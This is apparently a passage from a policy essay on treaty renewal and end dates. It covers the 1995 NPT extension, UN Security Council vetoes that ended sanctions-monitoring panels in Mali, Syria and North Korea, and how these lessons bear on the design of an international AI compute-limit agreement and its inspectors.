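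This is good evidence that the parties could not vote to end the treaty immediately. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a deadlock, because negotiators who expected the conference to reach a decision may never have settled that question. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) cites a 1994 warning that a "hung conference" could throw the treaty's continued application into doubt.

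Graham also argued that the conference could not attach new conditions to an extension. Adding conditions would take an amendment, which any nuclear power in the treaty could block. A majority could therefore choose how long the treaty lasted but could not make its survival depend on disarmament.

The *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT* (1994), by South Africa's Office of the Chief State Law Adviser, offered a way around this limit, at least in practice. It argued that extending the treaty for successive "periods" would be a real alternative only if the parties could decide something between one period and the next. Otherwise, four periods of five years would be no different from one period of twenty, and an endless series of periods would be no different from indefinite duration. The parties could make that decision at a review conference near the end of each period.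 According to the opinion, they could choose either a "negative" mechanism, under which the next period would start unless they voted to stop, or a "positive" one, under which it would start only if a majority voted to continue. If they chose a single fixed period instead, the treaty would end with it, because Article X.2 provided for only one extension conference.

| Outcome in 1995 | What follows | Leverage left to states without nuclear weapons |
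|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | No further decision on duration | Criticism at review conferences, or withdrawal |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends on the chosen date | Some, in talks on a replacement, but the ban on their neighbours would lapse too |
| Successive periods, "negative" | The next period starts unless a majority stops it | Weak, unless a majority is ready to end the treaty |
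| Successive periods, "positive" | The next period starts only if a majority votes for it | Strong at the end of each period |
| No decision, if Graham was right | The treaty continues until a majority agrees otherwise | Weak, though a later vote remains possible |
| No decision, if India and Nigeria were right | The treaty ends | None afterwards, but the threat of deadlock would be strong beforehand |

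If a deadlock would end the treaty, states that wanted disarmament could withhold their votes until the nuclear powers offered something, but if the treaty would stay in force, the nuclear powers could let the conference fail. The United States held to Graham's view, and Craig and colleagues argue that states resisting indefinite extension would therefore have gained nothing and displeased the United States. This slightly overstates the case, because even on Graham's account a deadlock would have left the treaty's duration open to a later majority vote, whereas a decision for indefinite extension would settle it.

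### Collecting a majority

Because Article X.2 required a majority of all the parties, every absent state counted against an extension. Only 84 of the 140 parties took part in the 1990 review conference. At that turnout, an extension would have needed the votes of 71 of the 84 states taking part.

US officials believed that most of the absent states would support them if they came. According to Craig and colleagues, the officials therefore proposed moving the 1995 conference from Geneva to New York, where more small states had diplomatic missions. They also encouraged new states to join the treaty in time to vote, and the US Department of Energy paid for a representative of Palau to fly in. Of the 178 parties, 175 attended, as Dhanapala and Rydell (2005) record in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan ambassador, presided over the conference.

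About 25 Western states, most of them in NATO, and about 20 states from the former Soviet bloc all supported indefinite extension. China formed a group of its own. The Non-Aligned Movement, a loose association of mostly developing countries, had more than 100 members among the parties and could have decided the matter alone, but its members were divided. When the movement's ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, in the second week of the conference, South Africa and Benin led the support for indefinite extension, and the meeting ended without a common position.

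The United States and its allies had sought this division by approaching non-aligned governments one at a time. Shortly before the conference, the US secretary of state pointed out that American aid had saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Venezuela's ambassador resigned in the final week, after his government dropped its opposition to indefinite extension. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, who helped run the campaign, accepted that powerful countries had applied pressure but called it "simply wrong" to attribute the outcome to that pressure.

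Fear of pressure was also behind a long dispute over voting procedure, which the parties never settled. The non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot, and the Western and Eastern groups wanted an open one.

### From three drafts to no vote

In the opening debate, 79 states spoke in favour of indefinite extension, according to a count by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, that Dhanapala and Rydell cite. That was 11 short of a majority of the 178 parties. By 5 May the parties had three drafts in front of them:

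- Canada and 104 co-sponsors proposed to extend the treaty indefinitely and without conditions.
- Mexico proposed indefinite extension together with calls for a ban on nuclear tests and other steps towards disarmament.
- Eleven non-aligned states, led by Indonesia, proposed 25-year periods that would follow one another unless the parties voted to stop.

Canada's draft had more than enough sponsors to pass. But the parties had agreed to vote on all the drafts at the same time, and many of Canada's co-sponsors also liked the Mexican text, so Dhanapala was not sure it would pass. He also feared that a divided vote would damage confidence in the treaty, even if indefinite extension won. On 8 May he persuaded the conference to put off its decision for 48 hours. He used the time to finish a compromise he had been negotiating with representatives of 25 states.

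The compromise began with a speech on 19 April by Alfred Nzo, the foreign minister of South Africa, which had recently given up its nuclear weapons. Nzo said his country would support indefinite extension in principle. He also asked for principles the parties could use to measure progress, and for stronger reviews of the treaty. Dhanapala asked the South African delegation to turn these ideas into two documents, and other states added to them.

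One of the resulting decisions strengthened the reviews. The parties would hold a review conference every five years, after three preparatory meetings that would discuss disarmament as well as procedure. Another decision listed "principles and objectives", including a test ban treaty by the end of 1996, early agreement on a treaty to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons, and continued efforts by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals. Dhanapala described both decisions as politically binding, while only the decision on the treaty's duration was legally binding.

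The decision's wording allowed opponents to let it pass without endorsing it. A draft of 7 May had the conference decide "by consensus", but some states objected and Dhanapala removed the words. In the final text, the parties recorded that a majority favoured indefinite extension and that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes this as a consensus that a majority existed.

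A dispute over the Middle East then held up the agreement. Fourteen Arab states had introduced a resolution calling on Israel, which was outside the treaty, to join without delay. The parties could not agree to name Israel. The United States, Britain and Russia eventually sponsored a text that called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and urged all states outside the treaty to join it. On 11 May the conference adopted the three decisions and this resolution without a vote.

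### What the deadline won

Earlier review conferences had given the nuclear powers little reason to make concessions. The 1980 and 1990 conferences ended without an agreed declaration, mainly because of disputes over disarmament and a test ban, but the treaty stayed in force. Before the 1995 conference, the nuclear powers made several concessions. In the test ban talks, the United States stopped insisting on a right to leave after ten years, and Britain and France dropped their demand to keep testing in exceptional circumstances. On 11 April, six days before the conference opened, the UN Security Council adopted a resolution on security assurances for states without nuclear weapons.

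Dhanapala and Rydell credit the non-aligned states with much of what followed, because without their resistance the conference would simply have adopted Canada's draft. They endorse Westdal's description of the result as "permanence with accountability". Dhanapala chaired the conference, so his account is better evidence of how the parties reached the package than of its value.

Some of the concessions might have come without a deadline. Craig and colleagues observe that by the mid-1990s the major nuclear powers had enough test data to maintain their weapons programmes, and that a test ban would make it harder for other states to develop nuclear weapons. But the timing of the Security Council resolution suggests that the conference at least sped up the concessions. The test ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996, within the time the parties had set.

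The deadline seems to have had little effect until it was close. US and Soviet stockpiles peaked in the 1980s, more than halfway through the treaty's first term. By some estimates, there were more nuclear weapons in 1995 than when the treaty began. The useful concessions came mostly in the last few years, when governments began counting votes.

### What the states without nuclear weapons gave up

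Craig and colleagues regard the outcome as a near-total victory for the United States. In their view, the states without nuclear weapons gave up their only leverage in return for promises that nobody could enforce. France and China tested nuclear weapons shortly after the conference. By 2024 the test ban treaty had still not entered into force, negotiations on nuclear material for weapons had not begun, and the resolution on the Middle East had produced no weapons-free zone. Switzerland had told the conference that it expected the five nuclear powers to agree on a timetable for deep cuts by 2000, but they never did. Washington and Moscow have greatly reduced their arsenals since 1995, but mainly through their own decisions and bilateral treaties.

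There is strong evidence that the nuclear powers did not keep many of their promises, but it is less clear how much leverage the other states had before they agreed to the extension. They could threaten the treaty's future, but most wanted it to survive because it also restrained their neighbours. The argument that they gave up leverage also fits poorly with the claim by Craig and colleagues that resisting states would have gained nothing from a deadlock. If that claim is right, those states already had little leverage. Craig and colleagues also accept that nobody can know whether a harder line would have brought more disarmament.

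The clearest loss from indefinite extension was the chance to vote again on the treaty's future. Under Indonesia's draft, the parties could have voted in 2020, with 25 years of evidence about whether the nuclear powers had kept their word. Dhanapala personally preferred an arrangement of this kind. Its weakness was that the treaty would have continued unless a majority voted to end it, and few states would have wanted to go that far. A "positive" mechanism would have given critics more leverage, because the nuclear powers would have had to win a new majority every 25 years, but it would also have put the treaty at risk each time.

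The deadline therefore produced commitments, but most of them were due after it had passed. The states without nuclear weapons granted a legally binding extension at once and received political promises in return. They could still criticise the nuclear powers at review conferences, or withdraw. Withdrawal is a weak threat from a state that wants the treaty to last, although Dhanapala and Rydell warn that broken promises could eventually drive states to leave.

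### How an AI agreement would differ

Parties to an AI agreement could make the same exchange. Near the end of a five-year term, some governments might offer to make the treaty permanent if others promised more inspections or more spending on safety research. They would do better to ask others to fulfil these promises before the extension takes effect, or to grant only another fixed term until they do. The drafters should also specify what happens if the parties cannot decide on an extension. Article X.2 did not settle this, so the most powerful party could insist on the answer that suited it.

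The United States' success in 1995 would be harder to repeat with an AI agreement. It needed the support of 90 of 178 parties and could win them over one by one, whereas a treaty between only China and the United States would require both to agree. Craig and colleagues also attribute the result to American dominance after the Soviet collapse. In 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union together had failed to get a treaty of indefinite duration. If China and the United States remain rivals in AI, a smaller state under pressure from one could turn to the other for support.

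The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also easier to make permanent because its central rule, a ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, meant much the same in 1995 as it had in 1970. A compute threshold in an AI agreement, by contrast, would need regular revision.

The most important difference is that no nuclear power wanted to leave in 1995. The treaty let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons while forbidding them to everyone else, so the five had more to lose if it ended than most of the states threatening to withhold their votes. A compute threshold would restrict the leading AI state as well as its rivals. If that state came to find the limit burdensome, a fixed end date would give it leverage over the governments that wanted the AI agreement to continue.

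## Blocking renewal in the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions, sent peacekeepers and appointed investigators, both with and without end dates. A substantive decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. In several cases, one permanent member has ended the work of monitors while the rules they monitored stayed in force.

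### Two vetoes with one name

The Council must pass a new resolution to lift open-ended sanctions, so any permanent member can keep them in place by vetoing it. If sanctions expire after a year, the Council needs a new resolution to extend them, and a veto lets them lapse. Members without a veto can also block either resolution if at least seven of the Council's 15 members don't vote for it.

The legal scholar David Caron, in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy, called a permanent member's power to block the termination of a resolution the "reverse veto". *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) sets out his argument. Caron concluded that a Council resolution does not lapse with time, so a permanent member that likes a measure can preserve it long after other members have changed their minds. He proposed that the Council include in a resolution a separate voting rule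 for ending it, so that a large majority could end the measure over a permanent member's objection. If the rule required 12 of the Council's 15 votes, for example, it would take four members to keep the measure in force instead of one.

Other writers use "reverse veto" for the opposite power, a veto on renewal. In Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026), it means a permanent member's power to stop the Council from continuing Iran's relief from sanctions. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether a measure survives or ends when the Council is deadlocked.

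### From open-ended sanctions to time limits

The Council imposed a near-total trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no end date. After the war, it tied relief largely to Iraq's disarmament, which the Council itself had to confirm. The embargo contributed to hunger, malnutrition and disease, and by the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to relax it. Galbraith notes that the US veto on termination prevented this. The Council lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after the United States and its allies had overthrown the Iraqi government.

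The United States cited the Council's resolutions from the 1991 Gulf War as part of its legal case for invading Iraq in 2003. A permanent member that objected to this use of the resolutions could not have had them repealed, because the United States could have used the same veto to block the repeal.

In *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, Oette (2002) connects this experience to the Council's later turn away from sanctions without time limits. In May 2000 the Council adopted Resolution 1298, which imposed a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea during their border war. The two countries signed a peace agreement that December, and the embargo expired the following May without the Council having to vote to end it. The Council soon also put time limits on new sanctions against Liberia and the Taliban.

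Time limits solved the problem Caron had identified and suited the permanent members better than his proposal, which would have let a large majority overrule any of them. With a time limit, any permanent member can end a measure by blocking its renewal, but none can keep it in force on its own. Galbraith argues that this makes a doubtful member more likely to let the measure pass in the first place.

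The Council has sometimes tried to guide the later decision on renewal. When it limited some sanctions on Liberia to one year in 2001, it said it would consider Liberia's compliance before extending them. But Galbraith finds it unclear whether such a standard can be enforced, and a permanent member could presumably still veto an extension for any reason.

The Council's sanctions on North Korea, which began in 2006, have no end date, but the Council had to renew the mandate of the experts who monitored them about once a year. Russia or China could therefore end the monitoring alone by vetoing a renewal, although neither could end the sanctions without US, British and French consent.

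### Four measures that met a veto

The table shows four cases in which a permanent member vetoed the renewal of a UN measure. The votes are in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Measure | Date and vote | Vetoed by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeping and police missions in Bosnia | 30 June 2002: 13–1–1 | United States | Continued after a deal on another subject |
| Investigators of chemical attacks in Syria | 24 October 2017: 11–2–2; 16 November: 11–2–2; 17 November: 12–2–1 | Russia | Investigators' mandate ended; the ban on chemical weapons stayed |
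| Sanctions on Mali and their monitors | 30 August 2023: 13–1–1 | Russia | Both ended |
| Monitors of sanctions on North Korea | 28 March 2024: 13–1–1 | Russia | Monitors' mandate ended; the sanctions stayed |

In 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the missions in Bosnia, although it had no objection to their work. The International Criminal Court was about to begin operating, and Washington wanted to protect American peacekeepers from prosecution. After the veto, the Council kept the missions going with two short extensions. On 12 July it agreed to give peacekeepers from countries outside the court 12 months of immunity, and it then renewed the missions. A state can therefore use a deadline to win a concession on something else if the other members value the expiring measure more than it does.

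However, that concession also had an end date. The Council renewed it in 2003, but in 2004 the United States dropped its request to extend it for another year because it did not have enough support.

In the Syrian case, the Council created a joint team of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on these weapons. The team was created in 2015 to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, and the Council renewed it in 2016. In October 2017 the team was about to report on a sarin attack in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, said the Council should see the report before deciding on renewal, and vetoed an extension two days before the report came out. In the report, the investigators held the Syrian government responsible for the attack. Russia vetoed another proposed extension in November, and the next day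 vetoed a 30-day extension meant to leave time for talks.

The sanctions on Mali had the same end date as the monitoring, so when Russia blocked renewal, the asset freezes and travel bans lapsed too. Mali's government had asked for the sanctions to end, but the Council's three African members did not support the request. Ungar writes in *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* that Western diplomats suspected Russia was retaliating against the monitors, who had documented sexual violence involving Wagner, a Russian private military company.

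Russia had also proposed a draft that would have kept the sanctions for one last year but ended the monitoring immediately. No other member voted for it. The draft fits the Western diplomats' explanation, because Russia was willing to accept another year of sanctions if the monitors left.

### Sanctions on North Korea without their monitors

The panel of experts on North Korea began work in 2009. It had up to eight members, including experts from China and Russia, and reported on breaches such as arms sales, smuggling and cyber theft. In March 2023 the Council unanimously extended the panel's mandate to 30 April 2024 (UN Press, 2023). A year later, Russia opposed another extension. Lederer (2024), of the Associated Press, reported that Western governments accused Russia of protecting its purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine.

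Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, gave a different reason, complaining that the sanctions on North Korea, unlike others, were not subject to review, according to UN News' *General Assembly debates Russia's veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel*. China also argued that sanctions should not be "carved in stone". Ungar writes that Russia had proposed before the vote to make the sanctions themselves subject to renewal, but that the United States and its allies refused.

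Russia could not end the sanctions, but it could end the monitoring by vetoing the panel's renewal. It offered to keep the panel for another year if the other members gave the sanctions an end date, which would have let Russia end them by vetoing their first renewal. The other members refused, which preserved the sanctions but meant losing the panel. Either outcome would have helped Russia, so it may have had both in mind, and nothing in the public record shows which it wanted more.

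The other members made smaller concessions, which did not satisfy Russia. They postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March to allow more negotiation, according to Security Council Report (2024), an independent organisation that follows the Council. The Maltese ambassador said that the draft also linked the panel's renewal to wider discussions about sanctions and dialogue (Malta's mission to the UN, *Security Council adoption of the mandate renewal*, 2024).

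In October 2024 eleven countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They were the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The team published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and a second in October 2025, on North Korean cyber operations. No permanent member can veto the team, and the team can criticise Russia without needing Russia's vote for renewal the following year.

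But the new team has no mandate from the Council. The Council had urged all UN members to cooperate with the old panel, but it has not asked governments outside the new team to help it. China and Russia, North Korea's most important partners, do not take part. The old panel's findings could carry weight because its members came from both sides. Governments that dislike the new team's findings can more easily dismiss them as the opinion of a rival group.

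The investigators in Syria eventually got a stronger successor. In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected but could not block the decision, because the convention gives no state a veto and lets a two-thirds majority decide. The OPCW team issued its first findings in April 2020, more than two years after the old investigators lost their mandate.

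### How threats change a renewed mandate

Vetoes on renewals are rare. They are a small share of the 320 vetoes that Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts on 264 drafts and amendments between the UN's founding and the end of 2025. None of the four vetoes in 2025 blocked a renewal. Two concerned the war in Gaza and two concerned amendments to a text on Ukraine. However, members can threaten a veto to change the terms of a measure that they let continue.

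Some of the demands behind veto threats are small. Ungar reports that in 2023 Russia privately threatened to veto sanctions on the Somali armed group Al-Shabaab unless Britain removed a brief reference to Eritrea. Similar wording had appeared every year since 2009, but Eritrea had since begun to side with Russia in UN votes on Ukraine. The threat reflected this change in relations and had little to do with whether the sanctions worked.

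Other changes affect what a measure does or how long it lasts. In 2022, African members, with Chinese and Russian support, persuaded the Council to stop requiring the Congolese army to notify the UN when it moved weapons around the country. In 2023, African members and the United Arab Emirates secured an end date for the previously open-ended sanctions on Sudan. The Council has since renewed those sanctions, so a measure given an end date does not necessarily lapse.

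It is hard to say how much of this the veto explains. The African members have no veto, but supporters of sanctions often need their votes to reach the required nine. In May 2024 the Council renewed the arms embargo on South Sudan with exactly nine votes. Ungar warned that the embargo might not survive its next renewal, after Pakistan replaced Japan on the Council. The Council renewed it in May 2025, again with nine votes in favour and six abstentions. One more abstention would have ended the embargo without a veto.

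Private threats also leave little evidence, so lists of vetoes understate the permanent members' influence. But a member may make a threat it would not carry out, or ask for a change that others would have accepted without a threat. The cases show that threats can change a mandate, but not how often they do.

Pressure can end a mandate without a veto, as happened recently with the peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon. The force helps monitor an area where, under a 2006 Council resolution, only the Lebanese state and the UN may have armed personnel. In August 2025, after the United States pressed for the mission to close, the Council voted unanimously to extend it one last time, until 31 December 2026. Members that wanted to keep the force longer got 16 more months and an orderly withdrawal. The rules in the 2006 resolution have no end date and will still apply after the force leaves.

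Members can also weaken monitors between renewals by putting "holds" on the appointment of particular experts. This leaves posts empty, so a mandate can remain in force with too few people to carry it out. Ungar cites press reports that in 2021 Russia was placing holds on appointments to four panels at once.

The risk of losing their mandate may affect how monitors behave. Galbraith points out that people who carry out a Council decision have reason to pay attention to each permanent member if they want the Council to renew their work. This can be useful if it makes them correct mistakes or stay within their powers, but it can also discourage them from reporting on a permanent member. The panels on Mali and North Korea reported evidence that embarrassed Russia anyway, and Russia later vetoed the renewal of both, which may make future monitors more cautious.

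### Permanent AI limits with temporary inspectors

Like the sanctions on North Korea, an AI agreement could have permanent limits but monitoring that must be renewed every year. Governments might accept a permanent compute threshold but be wary of letting foreign inspectors into their data centres indefinitely. If renewing the inspectors' mandate needed the consent of every major party, any one of them could end the inspections and leave the threshold in place.

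A state could block renewal without withdrawing from the treaty or openly rejecting its limit. It would probably not be in breach either, because the treaty gives it the right to vote against a new mandate. Turning inspectors away, by contrast, violates a duty to admit them, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a serious enough violation can entitle the other parties to suspend their own obligations. If renewal were blocked, the other parties would still be bound by the limit but could no longer check whether the blocking state was complying.

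Even a short gap in inspections could matter. The extension that Russia vetoed in November 2017 would have lasted thirty days. In that time, ten thousand chips could complete a training run ten times larger than the MIRI draft allows. Returning inspectors might find records of the run, but the state would have had time to delete them and could already have copied the model.

A group of governments would find it harder to replace AI inspectors than to replace the UN panel on North Korea. The panel never had access to North Korean weapons sites. It relied mainly on satellite images, shipping records, financial data and information from governments, and the eleven countries can still collect much of this evidence. Satellites can locate a large data centre and give some idea of its power use, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.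 Inspectors would need access to the site or its equipment to find out, and a group of other governments could not give them that access.

Parties might also begin to suspect states that were keeping to the limit. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. Iraq was still obliged to disarm, but while the inspectors were away other governments had far less evidence of whether it had. The United States invaded in March 2003 partly because it believed that Iraq had stocks of banned weapons, and later searches found none. Many other things contributed to that mistake, including decisions made after the inspectors returned. Still, a government that could not check a rival's data centres might reasonably plan as if the rival were exceeding the limit, and start a large training run of its own.

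The risk from annual renewal would build up over time. If each renewal had an independent 5% chance of failing, the inspectors would have a 40% chance of losing their mandate within ten years. Renewal every five years would give a hostile party fewer opportunities to block it, although each vote would probably attract more bargaining.

Drafters could avoid most of this by giving the inspectors the same duration as the limit. If both were permanent, a state that wanted to stop inspections would have to withdraw or break the treaty. If both had a fixed term, as the sanctions on Mali and their monitors did, a refusal to renew would at least release every party from the limit at the same time. If governments insist on reviewing the inspections, the treaty could let the mandate continue until a two-thirds majority agreed to change or end it. In a treaty between only China and the United States,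 a two-thirds majority would require both countries.

The inspectors' budget and appointments would need similar protection, since a party could stop their work by blocking either. Russia opposed the 2019 OPCW budget, which included money for the new investigators, but the parties approved it by 99 votes to 27. If the budget had required consensus, Russia could have blocked the money even though it had failed to prevent the team's creation.

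The agreement could also let the parties suspend the limit if inspections stop. This would protect an honest party from having to comply while its rival might be cheating. But a state could then escape the limit by blocking the inspectors, and any state able to veto their mandate could in effect veto the renewal of the whole agreement.

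## How a leading AI state could leave by refusing to extend

A state that wants to leave an AI agreement can give notice of withdrawal, if the treaty permits it, or wait for an end date and refuse to extend. An end date makes a leading state more likely to leave only if refusing to extend is easier than withdrawing. Refusing usually is easier, but the difference matters less to a state determined to leave.

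### Withdrawal and non-renewal compared

To withdraw, a government has to send the other parties written notice. Most exit clauses require six or 12 months' warning but no reasons, as Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* (2012). Arms control treaties are the main exception, because their "extraordinary events" clauses require a state to give its reasons for leaving.

A government that lets a treaty expire also avoids sending a notice of withdrawal, which opponents at home could challenge in court. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government needed Parliament's authority before giving notice that it would leave the European Union. A South African court ruled that the government should have obtained parliament's approval before giving notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court, and the government revoked the notice in March 2017. Helfer discusses both cases in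 *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019).

The table assumes that the fixed-term treaty ends unless the parties extend it.

| | Withdrawing | Refusing to extend |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The departing state | Nobody |
| Warning | Usually six or 12 months | None, unless the treaty sets a deadline for deciding |
| Stated reasons | Usual in arms control | None |
| Changing course | The state can revoke its notice before it takes effect | The parties can agree to extend until the last day |
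| Duties on exit | Whatever the withdrawal clause requires | Only those that the treaty attaches to expiry |
| Other parties | Still bound to one another | Free of the treaty too |
| Blame | Falls mainly on the state that gave notice | Easier to share or dispute |

Blame is the hardest of these to predict. Before an end date, a leading state can propose an extension on terms it knows the others will reject, and then accuse them of ending the treaty. Blame for a withdrawal is harder to shift, because everyone knows which government gave notice.

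Duties written for a withdrawing state do not apply when the whole treaty lapses, unless the text says so. The MIRI draft would make a departing state surrender its covered chips, and the sister version on the If Anyone Builds It website places this duty on "the withdrawing state" in *Article XV*. If negotiators copied that article into a treaty with a five-year term, a leading AI state could avoid the duty by refusing to extend the treaty and letting it lapse. No state would have withdrawn, so every state would keep its chips. The inspectors meant to supervise the surrender would lose their mandate, and the rules for acting against a former party would lapse too.

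### When an end date loses the treaty

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. Let w be the leading state's loss from withdrawing, n its smaller loss from letting the treaty lapse, and G its gain from being free of the limit. Each figure combines money, security and reputation on one scale.

Under indefinite duration, the leader leaves if G is greater than w. At an end date, it leaves if G is greater than n. The end date therefore causes the leader to leave the treaty only when G is between n and w. The table shows the leader's choice if n is 2 and w is 6.

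| Gain from being free | Treaty with no end date | Treaty at its end date |
|---|---|---|
| G = 1 | Stays | Extends |
| G = 4 | Stays, because withdrawing would leave it 2 worse off | Refuses, and is 2 better off |
| G = 8 | Withdraws, and is 2 better off | Refuses, and is 6 better off |

When G is 4, the other parties could still save the treaty at its end date by offering the leader a concession worth more than 2 to it. Without an end date, they would not need to offer anything, because the leader's threat to withdraw would not be credible. The leader can therefore use an end date to win concessions even if the treaty survives.

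An end date can also delay a departure. A leader with a G of 8 would withdraw at once from a treaty with no end date. If the treaty had a year left to run, the leader would save 4 by letting it expire, and would probably wait unless an extra year of freedom was worth more than 4.

The model assumes G is the same however the leader leaves, which may be wrong when there are many parties. If the leader withdraws, its rivals are still bound by the limit, at least until they withdraw too. If the treaty lapses, every party is free at once. Suppose being free alone is worth 9 to the leader, but being free along with everyone else is worth only 4. The leader's net gain would then be 3 from withdrawing and 2 from refusing to extend, so it would withdraw.

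Advanced AI could also change w. Finke thinks that great powers would comply with an agreement mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is worth more to a state that still gains from trading with others, and a state with very advanced AI might gain little from trade with states that lacked it. In that case, w could fall while G rose, and the leader might leave without waiting for an end date.

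### The drawbacks of a costly exit

Drafters could try to hold the leader by making it lose a lot if it withdraws, but governments will consider that loss before they sign. Suppose a government sees an 80% chance that the treaty will be worth 2 to it, and a 20% chance that circumstances will change so much that it would lose 10 by staying in. If it can leave at a loss of w, the treaty's expected value is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × w. This is 0.4 when w is 6, so the government signs, but −0.2 when w is 9, so it stays out. The highest w it would accept is 8.

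Making it harder to leave may also encourage cheating. If the leader expects to lose 5 from a secret breach, raising w from 6 to 10 does not change its choice, because it would already rather cheat than withdraw. Helfer warns that exit terms that are too easy invite self-serving departures, while terms that are too strict may prevent an agreement or cause widespread violations if compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

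Some evidence suggests that longer notice periods do not put states off signing. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examines 619 environmental agreements and the states that signed them, mainly between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. A plausible reason is that a long notice period protects each party from the others leaving suddenly.

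This finding may not extend to AI. Peacock and colleagues think it makes little difference to a state whether an environmental agreement requires 12 or 24 months' notice of withdrawal, but a state racing for an AI lead would care a great deal about the extra year. Peacock and colleagues also found that states prefer types of withdrawal clause they have signed before. China and the United States have both accepted the "extraordinary events" clause in earlier treaties, but neither has experience of a clause that would make it give up its chips.

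Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found an exit clause in 60% of a random sample of 142 agreements, Helfer reports. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Peacock and colleagues report that, in a set of 86 agreements, notice periods tended to be longer where the parties had an incentive to cheat. An AI agreement would create that incentive, yet the four months' notice that Finke proposes is shorter than the notice period in most of those 86 agreements. The pattern shows what negotiators thought suitable, but not whether longer notice kept any state in a treaty.

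Some treaties also have a *waiting period*, a time at the start during which no party may withdraw. The Paris Agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. Helfer cites Koremenos's finding that waiting periods tend to be longer in treaties where governments may later be tempted to go back on their commitments. A waiting period would give an AI agreement some protection in its early years without making it expire afterwards.

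### Why cooperation can weaken before the deadline

Doubt about renewal can undermine a treaty while it is still in force. Game theorists study such problems with the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Suppose China and the United States each get a payoff of 3 in a round if both stay within the compute threshold, and 1 if both exceed it. If only one exceeds it, that state gets 5 and the other gets less than 1. After any violation, both exceed the threshold in every later round.

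A state that cheats gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2, but it then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round of the treaty. How much that future loss matters depends on two numbers. The *discount factor*, d, is the present value of receiving 1 in the next round, and r is the chance that the parties renew the treaty for another round. If they don't renew it, both exceed the threshold and get 1 from then on. The expected future loss from cheating is:

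2 × (dr + (dr)² + (dr)³ + …) = 2dr / (1 − dr)

Each state cooperates only if the discount factor, d, multiplied by the chance of renewal, r, is at least 0.5. If d is 0.95 and renewal is certain, dr is 0.95 and cooperation is clearly worthwhile. If the chance of renewal is only 50%, dr falls to 0.475 and each state does better by cheating straight away. At this discount factor, the chance of renewal has to be at least 53% for the states to cooperate.

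This version has a renewal decision after every round, so it best describes a treaty with very short terms. Longer terms make cooperation easier. If each renewal lasts for five rounds, a state that cheats in the last round of a term risks losing at least five rounds of cooperation, so a renewal chance of about 20% is enough to make it comply.

A treaty that allows only one extension has a different problem, because both states know which round will be the last. Neither has a reason to comply in that round. Since both will cheat then, neither can reward the other for complying in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Governments are unlikely to reason that far ahead, but they would have less to lose from cheating as the final date approached. Finke's terms would have this weakness if the two-year extension were the only one.

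The threshold for cooperation also rises with the reward for cheating. If a state could get 9 instead of 5 by cheating once, dr would have to be at least 0.75, and the chance of renewal at least 79%. The reward could be large in an AI agreement because a state would keep the model it had trained in breach of the treaty. Inspectors who detected a forbidden training run before it finished would reduce the reward, so better inspections would let a treaty withstand more doubt about renewal.

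### Preparing for expiry

A state can also prepare for the end date without breaking the treaty. Finke warns of such preparations. Under a simple compute threshold, a state could lawfully buy chips, build data centres, collect training data and test new designs in small runs.

Suppose a data centre takes four months to build and a training run takes one month. A state that had built its data centre in advance could finish its first model above the old limit one month after the treaty lapsed. An unprepared rival would need five months. The rival could foresee this and would have to prepare as well, even if it wanted to renew. Each government might then take the other's preparations as a sign that it intended to leave, which would make renewal less likely.

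Finke notes that the parties might have to extend the restrictions to cover preparations. This would make the agreement harder to enforce, partly because a new data centre also has lawful uses. A notice of withdrawal creates the same problem during the notice period. An end date can create it for as long as renewal is in doubt, which may be several years.

A company that wanted to train larger models would also know years ahead when governments had to decide on an extension, and could plan the lobbying that Finke expects around the end date. Under an indefinite treaty, it would have to persuade its government to withdraw, not just to delay a decision. Groups that wanted to keep the limit could organise around the same date, but they would have to persuade governments to extend every time the term ended.

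### The ABM and INF withdrawals

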